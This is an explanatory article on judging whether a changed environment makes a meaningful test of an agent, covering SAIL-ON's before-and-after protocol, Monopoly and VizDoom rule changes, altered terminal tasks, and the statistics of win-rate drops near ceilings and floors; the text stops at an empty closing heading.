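# Judging whether a changed environment is a meaningful test of an agent: performance drops, repeated seeds and baseline win rates

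## What a changed-environment test is and what would make one meaningful

A changed-environment test measures how well an agent performs after its environment changes. An agent is any program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether it plays a board game or types commands into a terminal. The evaluator takes an environment in which the agent already performs well, alters a rule, the physics, what the agent can observe or the tools it can use, and runs the agent again. Much of the literature calls such an alteration a "novelty"; "change" means the same thing here.

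*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a language-model agent must start a server in the background, train a simple regression model and register the model with the server. Agents usually start the server with nohup, a standard command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. In the changed environment, a script also named nohup runs in place of the real command and does not launch the server. The task instructions do not mention this change. The server still starts without nohup.

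GPT-5.4-mini got the same error message in two runs. In one, it read the launch log, identified nohup as the obstacle, started the server without it and passed all three of the task's tests. In the other, it kept retrying launch commands that contained nohup and failed all three tests.

The failed run is hard to interpret on its own. The model solved the changed task in the other run, so the failure may have been bad luck. If both runs had failed, an evaluator would want to know whether there was any way around the obstacle. Games raise the same difficulty. In *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023) changed Monopoly so that players could move only when the two dice matched, and in another version so that players lost $500 for passing GO. Their agent won less often under the first rule and slightly more often under the second. Neither result shows by itself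 whether the rule makes a good test.

### The before-and-after design

Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022) set out the usual design as a protocol in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*. During training, the agent sees only instances of the original environment, where an instance is one game, level or problem. The evaluation consists of trials, each of which runs as follows.

1. The agent works through a series of original instances, attempting each one once, in a fixed order.
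2. At some point the evaluator switches, without announcement, to instances of the changed environment. Every later instance in the trial comes from there.
3. For each instance the evaluator records the agent's score, together with the agent's own estimate of the probability that a change has occurred.
4. At the end of the trial the evaluator resets the agent to its initial state.

The agent is not told how many instances come before or after the switch, so it cannot use timing to detect the change. It can learn during a trial, but it is reset before the next one, so it meets the change for the first time in every trial. Pinto and colleagues tried the protocol on the physics game Angry Birds with 18 changes. They ran 50 trials for each change, and each trial had 10 to 20 original levels followed by 100 changed ones.

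Other evaluators use a simpler version, in which the agent doesn't experience a switch from one environment to the other. Bercasio and his co-authors ran whole tournaments under the ordinary rules and separate tournaments under each new rule. Singh and her co-authors build pairs of tasks, one original and one changed, with the same instructions and grading. A language model's expectations about the original environment come largely from its training. For example, it expects nohup to work because nohup normally does. The simpler version still shows whether scores differ between the two environments, but it doesn't measure how many changed instances an agent needs before it notices the change.

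Scores from before the switch are worth recording, even when the interest is in what happens afterwards, because a change can raise or lower the best achievable score for everyone. Pinto and colleagues call a change a *bonus* if the best agents can score higher after it than a baseline agent scored before it, a *hazard* if they can only score lower, and *neutral* if the two are about equal. A baseline agent is a competent existing agent with no special equipment for handling change. Under one hazard in Angry Birds, an agent rated 0.12 on an index where 0.5 means parity with the baseline agents' scores *before* the change. Against the same baseline agents' scores *after* the change, it rated 0.74. The agent was handling the new conditions much better than the baseline agents, although the first figure alone looks like a collapse.

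The design belongs to Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a research effort that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started in 2019. In the announcement, DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), programme manager Ted Senator asked how an AI system would cope if the rules of chess changed mid-game, so that the board grew or rooks could move like bishops. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". The effort aimed to produce a science that could characterise and measure novelty, and AI systems able to act well when they met it.

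The call also criticised the existing practice of having researchers invent the novelties used to test their own solutions. SAIL-ON therefore had one group of teams write software to generate changes in a chosen domain, while another group built agents without knowing what those changes would be. Teams in the first group had to pick a domain, such as Monopoly, where a working AI system already existed, so that its ordinary performance could serve as the baseline. The work began in November 2019 and was due to end in 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020). DARPA's *SAIL-ON* programme page now lists it as complete.

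### Three questions behind one number

Suppose an agent wins 70% of its games before a change and 20% after it. That drop alone doesn't show that the change makes a demanding test, because it is direct evidence on only one of three separate questions.

A fall of 50 percentage points suggests that the change mattered to this agent, provided that its results don't usually vary that much. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the change didn't matter, because an agent that gets round a new obstacle every time shows no drop even though the change affected it. Singh and colleagues found that all seven of their models took more turns on changed tasks, and that the models which adapted best added the most turns. The size of a drop therefore depends on both how much the change disrupts the agent and how well the agent recovers, which is one reason to judge changes with an agent that does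 not adapt much.

A drop in performance doesn't show whether an agent can pass the test. Under one of the changes that Bercasio and his co-authors made to the shooting game VizDoom, their agent won no games. That is the largest drop possible, and it could result from either a difficult but fair test or a game that nobody could win. Telling these apart takes a different kind of evidence, such as a known strategy that still works.

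Judging whether a test distinguishes between agents requires results from at least two of them. If a change lowers every agent's score by 20 points, their ranking stays the same. Singh and her co-authors found a more informative result on a set of 140 task pairs. GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 were nearly tied on the original tasks, solving 94.5% and 92.7%, but they solved 61.9% and 74.7% of the changed tasks.

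### Relevance, noticeability and controllability

*Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation* (Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues, 2022) gives three conditions that a change to an environment must meet for an agent to have both a reason and an opportunity to learn from it.

- A change is **relevant** if it affects performance: some way of behaving earns a different expected score in the changed environment than in the original.
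- It is **noticeable** if it leads to different observations: some way of behaving produces sequences of observations that almost always occur in the changed environment and almost never in the original.
- It is **controllable** if it rewards behaviour differently: some way of behaving does better in the changed environment than the strategy that was best in the original.

Changes to CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, can fail each condition. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a second cart and pole that the agent cannot see and that never touch the first. Altering the hidden pole is neither noticeable nor relevant to the balancing task. The paper also describes a sideways force on the cart that is stronger than the agent's own push.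 This change is highly relevant but not controllable, because the pole falls whatever the agent does.

Boult and his co-authors got their most surprising result by changing gravity. They built a near-optimal agent that predicts the effect of each push using fixed assumptions about the physics, then changed gravity without updating the agent. Within reasonable limits, its performance did not suffer, even though its predictions now used the wrong value for gravity. A sideways force weak enough for the agent to resist did hurt performance, because such a force changes which push is right.

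The gravity result does not prove that gravity is irrelevant to CartPole. Dannenhauer and colleagues define a change as relevant if *some* behaviour scores differently because of it, and a less skilled agent's score might well change under the stronger gravity. A real fall in one baseline agent's score is therefore enough to establish relevance, but an unchanged score does not rule it out. Evaluators also cannot always judge relevance by inspection. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a Monopoly change that looks minor but lowers the expected revenue from owning a whole colour group, because players become less likely to land on its properties one after another.

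Controllability is also easy to confuse with solvability, meaning whether some strategy available to the agent still achieves the task. A controllable change need not be solvable, because a new strategy may improve on the old one and still lose every game. CartPole with slightly altered gravity is still solvable, but if the old strategy remains the best one available, the change is not controllable and the agent has nothing to learn.

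The evidence for these conditions is still incomplete. Dannenhauer and his co-authors generated 136 changes to a data-network planning problem but tested them only for relevance, leaving the other two conditions to later work. They argue that all the changes were noticeable because the domain was fully observable. Their definition of relevance calls for comparing one behaviour in two environments, but they computed one plan from the old model of the environment and one from the new model, ran both in the *changed* environment, and counted the change as relevant if the costs differed. This comes closer to testing whether knowing about the change helps the agent, which is nearer to controllability.

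### Whether novelty belongs to the environment or to the agent

The same two groups disagree about what makes a change novel. For Boult and colleagues, a state of the world is novel to an agent if it differs by more than some threshold from every state the agent has met before. They apply this idea at three levels: the world itself, the world as it reaches the agent through its sensors, and the agent's internal recognition that something does not fit. Something can be novel at one level but not at another, as when a transmission glitch makes a familiar scene look new or the sensors miss a real change.

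Dannenhauer and his co-authors define novelty as a difference between two environments. Their definition takes into account what the agent can sense and do, but not its knowledge or strategy. They argue that this allows different agents to be compared on the same novelty. If novelty depended on experience, two agents would face the same novelty only if their histories were identical, and in practice they never are.

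Boult's group makes an argument that can serve as a reply. Any theory that produces novelties from a list of worlds and a list of permitted transformations describes a closed world, so it "must be incomplete" as an account of the unexpected. Dannenhauer's group would say that the space of transformations will contain surprises because it is far too large for a person to enumerate. This seems right in practice, but it does not answer the objection in principle, because the world is still closed however large it is.

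Later work has mostly adopted the agent-relative view. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, observe that a lamp's height may be new to a robot vacuum cleaner without affecting its cleaning. Flipping a room's layout disrupts an agent that has memorised the layout, but may not disrupt one that steers by measuring distances to nearby objects. They conclude that anyone comparing agents must control for such differences.

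For testing purposes, the two views are compatible. An evaluator can specify the change as a fact about the environment and measure its effect separately for each agent. For the terminal tasks, Singh and colleagues used a highly agent-relative method, building their changes around assumptions found in the successful runs of one model, GPT-5.5. They then checked whether other models ran into the same obstacles. Across the three task sets, between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs on changed tasks touched the altered component. This measurement showed that changes aimed at one agent were in the way of nearly all of them.

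### The arithmetic of a drop

Three pieces of arithmetic come up whenever someone compares scores before and after a change.

**Percentage points and relative change.** The *adaptation gap* is an agent's success rate in the original environment minus its success rate in the changed one, in percentage points. The relative drop is that gap divided by the original rate. The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders, as they do for two of the models that Singh and her co-authors ran on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work.

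| Model | Original | Changed | Gap in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.9% | 46.6% | 29.3 | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.0% | 13.3% | 14.7 | 53% |

GPT-5.4-mini lost twice as many points as GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-OSS-120B lost a larger share of its baseline. A cutoff of more than 20 points would include only GPT-5.4-mini, while a cutoff of more than 40% of baseline would include only GPT-OSS-120B. A "20% drop" is therefore ambiguous unless the report says whether it means points or a share of the baseline.

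Bercasio and colleagues ran their Monopoly agent through 20 tournaments of 10,000 games each under the original rules. Each tournament used a different *seed*, the number that starts the random generator behind the dice. The agent won an average of 6,943 games per tournament, with a standard deviation of 45.66. The standard deviation describes how far a single tournament's win count tends to differ from the average. The standard error describes how far the average is likely to be from its long-run value. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tournaments, which here is 45.66 / √20, or about 10.2 wins.

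Whether to use the standard deviation or the standard error depends on the comparison. If one new tournament ended 60 wins below the average, it would be 1.3 standard deviations low, which is not unusual. But suppose 20 new tournaments averaged 60 wins fewer. Both averages have a standard error of about 10.2 wins, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(10.2² + 10.2²), or 14.4 wins. The drop is more than four times that, so chance is a poor explanation.

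**The spread of a win count.** An evaluator can often predict the noise before running anything. If an agent plays *n* independent games and wins each with probability *p*, every game contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent games add up, so the standard deviation of the number of wins is

√(*n p* (1 − *p*)).

With 100 games and a win probability of 0.7, the standard deviation of the number of wins is √21, or about 4.6 wins, so the win rate has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 games, it is about 46 wins, or less than half a percentage point. Playing a hundred times as many games reduces the noise in the win rate by a factor of ten.

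For the Monopoly games, putting *n* = 10,000 and *p* = 0.6943 into the formula gives a standard deviation of 46.1 wins. The observed value was 45.66, so the seeds varied almost exactly as much as independent games should. Evaluators of language-model agents cannot count on such a close match, because their tasks differ in difficulty. Five runs on each of 87 tasks can't be treated as 435 runs with the same chance of success, because the model will fail all five runs of a task that is beyond it.

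## How one study graded changes to Monopoly and VizDoom

Bercasio and colleagues used the 20 unchanged Monopoly tournaments as a baseline and graded each new rule by how far it moved the same agent's win rate. They called this grade the change's *viability*. A viable change shifts the agent's performance enough to be worth keeping as a test. The agents were small game-playing programs, and their scores don't show what agents can do in 2026. The procedure is still instructive because they published enough numbers for a reader to work out what each grade means.

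Bercasio and his co-authors were mainly interested in where changes come from. People who invent changes by hand can get stuck on a few ideas, such as adding new kinds of object. The team had a program propose the changes and a software developer pick out and test the promising ones.

### Six steps from a proposal to a grade

1. The developer describes the game in T-SAL, a formal language that Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) set out in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*. For each action, a T-SAL file lists the conditions that must hold beforehand and the effects that follow. In the CartPole version, an agent can push a cart only if it controls that cart, and a push raises the cart's velocity.
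2. The developer runs a generator that makes random edits to this description. The generator comes from Dannenhauer and colleagues, who programmed 24 kinds of edit, such as removing a condition, adding an effect or altering the probability of an event. About 100 candidates are enough to choose from, and producing them takes five minutes.
3. The developer reads through the candidates and picks one, sometimes borrowing a condition or an effect from another. This takes about 30 minutes.
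4. The developer programs the chosen change into the real game. The first Monopoly change took an hour and later ones 20 minutes each.
5. The developer runs a baseline agent with and without the change and compares the results. This takes one to two hours for Monopoly and 30 to 60 minutes for VizDoom.
6. If performance has hardly moved, the developer adjusts a number in the change or a setting in the generator and tries again, or discards the change.

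Bercasio and colleagues estimate that each change takes two to four hours in total, not counting the first step. That step takes longer for anyone new to such languages, and mistakes in it carry through to the candidates. For example, the Monopoly file included extra turns after certain dice rolls, although the simulator did not have them, and the generator then proposed extra-turn rules that strayed too far from the original game.

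The paper describes its method as faster than invention by people alone, but it reports no timings for people working alone. Its claim that the method removes human bias also needs qualifying, because the developer still chooses one candidate from about a hundred. According to the paper, developers should get better with practice at spotting the candidates that will have a large effect. A preference for dramatic changes can therefore influence the choice at the third step, before any agent has played.

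The comparison in step 5 directly addresses only relevance, one of the three conditions that Dannenhauer and colleagues proposed. The developer has to judge by eye whether the agent could notice a change and whether a different strategy would do better under it. Bercasio and his co-authors also misstate the conditions at one point, defining bad changes as "irrelevant, noticeable, or controllable" when the last two words should be "unnoticeable" and "uncontrollable".

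### The GNOME simulator

The Monopoly games ran on GNOME (Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments), which Mayank Kejriwal and colleagues at the University of Southern California built for DARPA's SAIL-ON effort. GNOME keeps the rules and the players in separate code, so an evaluator can replace the function that pays $200 at GO with one that charges a wealth tax, without changing the agents or warning their developers.

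*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* describes four ready-made players. The simplest never trades or builds, and declares bankruptcy as soon as it runs out of cash. Two others follow fixed rules for building, mortgaging and trading, and the stronger one can offer property swaps to several opponents at once. The fourth uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) for some decisions, such as whether to buy the property it has landed on, and follows fixed rules for the rest.

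Kejriwal and his co-author Shilpa Thomas noticed that the stronger rule-based player can win less often, on average, when a second copy of it joins the game. An agent's Monopoly win rate therefore depends on its opponents. They also found that some rule changes stop games from ending. After they recoloured every property except Boardwalk and Park Place, two players would often own one of that pair each and refuse to sell, while the $200 collected at GO kept everybody solvent.

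GNOME's makers used before-and-after comparisons to judge agents. In the World Economic Forum's *How Monopoly is helping create the AI of the future* (2021), Kejriwal gives the example of an agent that wins 80% of its games before a change and 25% after it, which GNOME would flag as having plenty of room to improve. Bercasio and colleagues instead kept the agent fixed and used the size of the shift in its performance to judge the rule change.

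### Grading the Monopoly changes

Each game had four players: one agent trained by reinforcement learning and three opponents that all followed the same strategy. Unlike in standard Monopoly, players got no extra turn for rolling doubles and left jail automatically after one turn. Under these rules, the trained agent averaged 6,943 wins per tournament, while each opponent averaged 1,019. Four equally good players would have averaged 2,500 each.

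Bercasio and his co-authors do not say which learned agent they used. *Decision Making in Monopoly using a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2021) reports four agents that its authors trained on the same simulator, with win rates from 47.41% to 91.65%. One won 69.95% of its games, close to the 69.43% here, but it faced three different opponents, so the similar win rates do not show that it is the same agent.

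For each new rule, the learned agent played three tournaments of 10,000 games, with seeds 5, 10 and 999. The study graded the rule by how much the agent's win rate changed in either direction. The last column below converts the study's percentages into wins, from a baseline of 6,943.

| Viability | Change in win rate | Change in wins per 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.66% to 4% | 46 to 278 |
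| Medium | 4% to 9% | 278 to 625 |
| High | over 9% | over 625 |

The scheme's lowest threshold is the standard deviation in wins across the 20 unchanged tournaments, since 45.66 wins is 0.66% of 6,943. The paper gives no reason for setting the other thresholds at 4% and 9%.

The conversion treats the percentages as shares of the original win rate, although the results table is labelled "absolute" win rates. Most of the figures are negative, so they cannot be win rates. They cannot be changes in percentage points either, because one of them is −99.90% and an agent that starts at 69.43% can fall by at most 69.43 points. They make sense as relative changes, since falls of 99.90%, 99.87% and 99.94% leave the agent with about seven, nine and four wins in 10,000 games.

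According to *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), SAIL-ON's evaluators also divided an agent's win ratio after a change by the baseline agent's win ratio before it.

The next table shows some of the results. For Monopoly, the win rate after the change is calculated from the average of the three reported figures.

| Game | Change | Reported shift | Win rate after | Viability |
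|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | None | – | 69.4% | – |
| Monopoly | Players lose $500 at GO | +4.0% to +5.1% | 72.6% | Medium |
| Monopoly | Players gain $1,000 at GO | −19.5% to −22.1% | 55.1% | High |
| Monopoly | The last bidder in an auction cannot collect money | −96.0% to −96.5% | 2.6% | High |
| Monopoly | Players owe rent only if the owner is in jail | −99.9% | 0.07% | High |
| VizDoom | None | – | 99.1% | – |
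| VizDoom | Player loses 1 health point every 7 turns | – | 52.6% | High |
| VizDoom | Player turns a further 15 degrees left after rotating | – | 0.0% | High |

Of the 12 Monopoly changes, 11 earned a high grade and one, the $500 loss at GO, earned a medium grade. The $500 loss *raised* the agent's win rate by about 3.2 percentage points. If the bands had been in percentage points, this change would have been graded low, and the other 11 would have kept their grades. With seed 999, the rise was 4.04%, which put the change in the medium band by only about three wins in 10,000 games.

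Another change raised the win rate by about 15%, to roughly 80%, and received a high viability grade. Viability here therefore measures how strongly a rule affects the agent's results. If a highly viable rule makes the game easier, a good score under it may show very little about the agent's ability to adapt.

### Grading the VizDoom changes

VizDoom is a research version of the 1993 shooting game Doom. Bercasio and colleagues used a variant from Washington State University and placed four each of enemies, health packs, ammunition and traps in every game. Their agent could move in four directions, turn 45 degrees left or right, shoot or do nothing. After training on 100 ordinary games, it won 991 of 1,000 test games. They then ran 1,000 games under each of six new rules and graded a rule as high viability if the agent won less than 90% of them.

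All six changes passed easily. The agent's highest win rate was only 52.6%, when it lost a health point every seven turns. It won 46.0% of its games when it lost an ammunition clip every 40 turns, 39.8% when it was forced to make a quarter-turn every three turns, and 31.5% when it lost a health point with every change of position. It won four games in 1,000 when it lost two health points for rotating, and none when every rotation turned it a further 15 degrees to the left.

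Unlike the Monopoly scheme, the cutoff counts only falls in win rate, but the baseline was 99.1%, so an easier rule could have added at most nine wins per 1,000 games anyway. The paper reports a single batch of 1,000 games per rule and no repetition with other seeds. The lack of repetition matters little for these six changes, since the smallest fall was 46.5 percentage points.

The study defines the agent's performance as the share of the allotted time left when a game ends, but reports and grades only wins. This omission could matter more for subtler changes, because a rule that made the agent much slower without making it lose more games would look harmless.

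### Gaps in the published account

The paper describes nine Monopoly changes, numbered 0 to 8, but grades twelve, numbered 0 to 11. The three without descriptions shifted the win rate by about +15%, −49% and −21%, so readers can't tell from the paper which rule helped the agent most. They also have to assume that the two lists use the same numbering.

They do seem to correspond for number 0, the $1,000 bonus at GO, because the paper calls it "Experiment 0" when discussing how to revise changes. But the paper uses it there as an example of a change that might not affect performance much, and suggests that $500 could have a greater effect. In the paper's results, the agent won about a fifth fewer games with the $1,000 bonus.

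The paper does not explain how it turned the three results for each rule into one grade. It could have averaged the seeds, taken the smallest shift or required all three to agree. The choice does not affect the published grades, because the three results for each rule always fall in the same band. But if the rise with seed 999 had been slightly smaller for the $500 loss, one seed would have been in the low band and two in the medium band, and the choice could have changed the grade.

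The near-total losses are harder to interpret. Jail lasts only one turn in this version of the game, so a rule that requires rent only when the owner is in jail nearly abolishes rent, the main way players bankrupt one another. Some of those games may never have finished. The paper gives neither the opponents' wins under the new rules nor the number of unfinished games, and readers can't tell from four to nine wins in 10,000 games whether a better player could have won more.

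The largest gap is that Bercasio and his co-authors define low, medium and high viability but never say which grade a change needs to count as a test. They leave the minimum shift to the developer's judgement. They also say that they could generate, program and test a replacement for a low-graded change in under four hours. Their results include no low-graded changes, and they don't report how many they replaced, so readers can't treat 11 high grades out of 12 as the generator's success rate.

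## Choosing the baseline agent and its win rate before the change

Bercasio and colleagues judged their VizDoom changes with an agent that won 99.1% of its ordinary games and their Monopoly changes with one that won 69.4%. The starting win rate affects the judgment because the same damage can produce a small drop from one starting win rate and a large drop from another.

### The case for an agent that nearly always wins

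An agent near the *ceiling*, the highest possible score, is competent at the original task, so its failures after a change are easier to blame on the change. The VizDoom agent lost 9 of 1,000 ordinary games and 474 of 1,000 when its health dropped by one point every seven turns. Only about nine of those 474 losses would be expected without the change. The Monopoly agent lost 44.9% of its games when players collected $1,000 at GO, but it already lost 30.6% under the ordinary rules. Someone studying its lost games to learn how the new rule hurt it would mostly be reading games it might have lost anyway.

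A high starting score also leaves room for a large drop, and it is easy to measure precisely. The variance of a single game, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.009 at a win probability of 0.991 and 0.212 at 0.694. Over 1,000 games, the win rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points in the first case and 1.5 in the second. This advantage applies mainly to the score before the change, because if the change lowers the win rate towards 50%, the variance rises towards its maximum of 0.25.

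### Ties at the ceiling

Two agents that both win 99% of their games may differ a good deal in ability. If one then does better in the changed environment, an evaluator can't tell whether it adapted better or was already the stronger player. The problem is common in tests of language models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports that scores near the ceiling often don't distinguish models in ways that matter for their use.

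What a fixed set of tasks reveals can also depend on the agent. *SimGuide* (2026) compares several ways of representing a user's preferences for an agent, using the same benchmark with three language models. With Llama 3.3 70B, the least capable model, all five comparisons showed a statistically clear difference. With GPT-4o three did, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 only two did, because many of Claude's scores were already perfect. *SimGuide* recommends reporting the number of tasks with perfect scores alongside the average score, which takes no extra effort and would also suit before-and-after tests.

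Standard statistics may not reveal a ceiling or floor effect. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* simulates two groups that differ. As their scores are pushed towards one end of the scale, the measured difference shrinks towards zero and its confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) narrows. Equivalence tests then wrongly indicate that the groups are equivalent. An evaluator who sees a tiny drop with a narrow interval could likewise mistake a damaging change for a harmless one.

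### How one loss produces different drops

A simple model puts numbers on this distortion. Suppose that games vary in difficulty along a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that an agent with skill *s* wins whenever its skill exceeds the difficulty of the game. Its win rate is then

Φ((*s* − μ) / σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above the mean. The quantity in the outer brackets is the agent's margin, measured in standard units. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) uses a similar model, with images instead of games, to show how a small change in the test data could lower the accuracy of many image classifiers without changing their order.

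A win rate of 99.1% corresponds to a margin of 2.37, and a win rate of 69.4% to a margin of 0.51. If a change lowers both margins by 0.5 standard units, either by weakening the agents or by making the games harder, the first falls to 1.87 (a win rate of 96.9%) and the second to 0.01 (a win rate of 50.3%). The table shows the same calculation for other starting win rates.

| Win rate before | Win rate after losing 0.5 units | Drop in points | Relative drop |
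|---|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | 96.9% | 2.2 | 2% |
| 90.0% | 78.3% | 11.7 | 13% |
| 69.4% | 50.3% | 19.1 | 28% |
| 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 | 38% |
| 25.0% | 12.0% | 13.0 | 52% |
| 5.0% | 1.6% | 3.4 | 68% |

For Monopoly, Bercasio and colleagues graded a relative change of up to 4% as low and anything over 9% as high. By those bands, the same loss is low for the first agent and high for the third. Their two definitions of "high" also differ more than they appear to. On this model, a change has to cause a loss of 1.08 standard units to push the VizDoom agent below 90%, but a loss of only 0.17 units lowers the Monopoly agent's win rate by 9%. A VizDoom change therefore had to cause more than six times as large a loss to be graded high.

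The smaller drop from a win rate near 100% is harder to detect, even though results there vary less. With 1,000 games before the change and 1,000 after it, the fall from 99.1% to 96.9% is about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference, while the fall from 69.4% to 50.3% is about 8.9 times. The stronger agent would need to play roughly six times as many games to give equally strong evidence of the same loss.

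Improvements are hard to detect when the baseline agent already wins almost every time. One of the Monopoly changes raised the agent's win rate by about 15%, to roughly 80%, a gain of 0.33 standard units. The same gain would take the VizDoom agent from 991 wins in 1,000 to about 996. The difference between two such batches has a standard error of about 3.5 wins, so an evaluator could easily dismiss the gain as luck.

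The best baseline win rate therefore depends on how much the evaluator expects the change to hurt the agent. In this model, a loss of *L* units produces the largest drop in percentage points when the agent starts with a margin of *L*/2. The best baseline agent wins about 60% of its games if the expected loss is 0.5 units, and about 84% if it is 2 units. A near-perfect agent is useful for confirming that a change is drastic but is a poor choice for detecting a subtle one.

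The normal curve is an assumption that nobody has shown to hold for Monopoly or VizDoom games. Image classifiers' accuracies before and after a shift in the data do fall close to a straight line on the scale of standard units, but *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that two joined straight lines on the ordinary accuracy scale fitted almost exactly as well, and suggested that the fit to the normal curve might be a coincidence. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the straight line breaks down when the data contain spurious correlations, which are clues that usually accompany the right answer without being a reason for it. An agent that relies on one habit, such as always starting a server with nohup, may fail in a similarly uneven way when a change removes the thing it relies on.

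The exact figures depend more on the choice of curve than the general pattern does. If a logistic curve replaces the normal one, a loss that takes the Monopoly agent from 69.4% to 50.3% takes the VizDoom agent from 99.1% to 98.0%. Any curve that flattens near 100% will compress losses there. *Discourse on measurement* makes a related point about memory research, where equal effects on a memory's strength can produce unequal effects on the probability of recalling it. A claim that a change hurt one agent more than another therefore assumes that a particular scale is right, unless the two agents started with the same win rate.

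### Hidden damage or real robustness

A small drop near the ceiling could also mean that the agent is robust to the change. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. They presented every example in 24 ways that should not affect the answer, such as paraphrases, extra random characters and different sampling settings, and counted a model as robust on an example only if all 24 answers agreed. Performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the easiest dataset, which asks whether film reviews are positive, the models scored between 95% and 97% and answered consistently on 81% to 94% of examples. If their errors had been independent, they would have answered consistently on only 33% to 54%.

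So a model that has mastered a task seems harder to disturb. But these variations all preserved the meaning of the question, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say their conclusions may not extend to tool use or to changes that alter the meaning. Changed-environment tests usually break something that the agent's strategy depends on. A high score protects an agent less in these tests. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, fell from 94.5% to 61.9% on the altered terminal tasks.

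If someone only needs the job done, an agent with enough spare ability to keep winning despite the change is robust, and the small drop in its win rate correctly reflects that. The small drop is misleading when choosing test material, because the same change may defeat a slightly weaker agent or do more harm when combined with a second change. A win rate can't distinguish a harmless change from one that hurts the agent's play without making it lose, but a finer score sometimes can.

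Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, show how much information pass/fail scoring can discard. They rescored existing results from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests. The ten best models were statistically tied when a run passed by matching the median human contestant, but they separated into three groups when the same runs kept their contest scores. Requiring runs to match the contest winner instead was a poor remedy. It split the ten best newer models into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every task.

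They propose a score for positive quantities such as speed:

log(*J* / *J*_start) / log(*J*_ref / *J*_start),

where *J* is the agent's result, *J*_start a weak starting result and *J*_ref a human or expert reference. The score is 0 at the starting result and 1 at the reference, and it can rise to a limit of 3. Suppose that the reference solution doubles the speed of a database query. An agent that makes the query eight times as fast before a change and twice as fast after it passes both times, but its score falls from 3 to 1.

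This remedy requires a task with a measurable quantity. Dong and colleagues found that only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a threshold, and they found none in their samples from three other agent benchmarks. VizDoom does have a suitable quantity, the share of time left at the end of a game.

Records of successful runs can also help compare agents. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives a language-model judge pairs of transcripts in which both models solved the task, and uses the judge's comparisons to predict how well each model does on harder tasks. Across 16 models, the predictions had less than a fifth of the error of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of earlier ones. Simple features such as transcript length did not reliably beat that baseline. However, when the judging method was calibrated on models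 from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. The study compared models on unchanged tasks, so it supports using the method to rank agents that tie before a change more directly than using it to detect damage after one.

### Agents that already fail

An agent that fails every time before a change is at the *floor*, the lowest possible score, and cannot do worse after it. Just above the floor, the two ways of reporting a drop give very different results. In the table above, an agent that starts at 5% falls by only 3.4 points but loses 68% of its wins. Such a loss will tend to fall below a threshold set in points, but it will exceed a relative threshold even when it amounts to two or three games in a hundred.

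Singh and colleagues took precautions at both ends when they built their terminal tasks with a program called AGNI. At the floor, GPT-5.5 attempted each original task eight times, and AGNI kept the task only if at least one attempt succeeded. Their stated reason is that extra difficulty may leave a score of zero unchanged and so go unnoticed. One success in eight is a lenient requirement. A task that GPT-5.5 solves only 5% of the time still has a 34% chance of passing, since 1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34. The rule removes tasks that are hopeless for the agent, but it can let through tasks where a drop would be hard to measure. (AGNI also makes separate checks that the changed version is solvable.)

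When Singh and her co-authors sorted the 140 finished task pairs by difficulty, GPT-5.4-mini had perfect scores on many of the original tasks, which left too little spread to tell easy tasks from hard ones. They therefore added a weaker model, Ministral-14B. The only reference to this step in the paper's main text is to "a weak solver model", but there were two according to the appendix.

Each pair received one label for the difficulty of the original task (easy, medium or hard) and another for the relative drop after the change (low, medium or high). A language-model judge added three more labels for how plausible the change would be in real use, how faithfully the environment reproduced it, and what kind of mechanism it involved. The final sets were sampled across combinations of all five labels. The scores were used only to define these strata and, according to the appendix, "are not exclusion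 thresholds". A pair with a small drop could therefore still enter the test, whereas under a viability grade the same drop would count against it.

The relative drop divides by the original success rate, so it is undefined when that rate is zero. The requirement of one success in eight applied to GPT-5.5, so it does not guarantee that Ministral-14B ever solved the original task. Singh and colleagues advise reading any gap alongside the success rates before and after the change, because its size depends partly on how competent the agent was to begin with.

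### Win rates that depend on opponents

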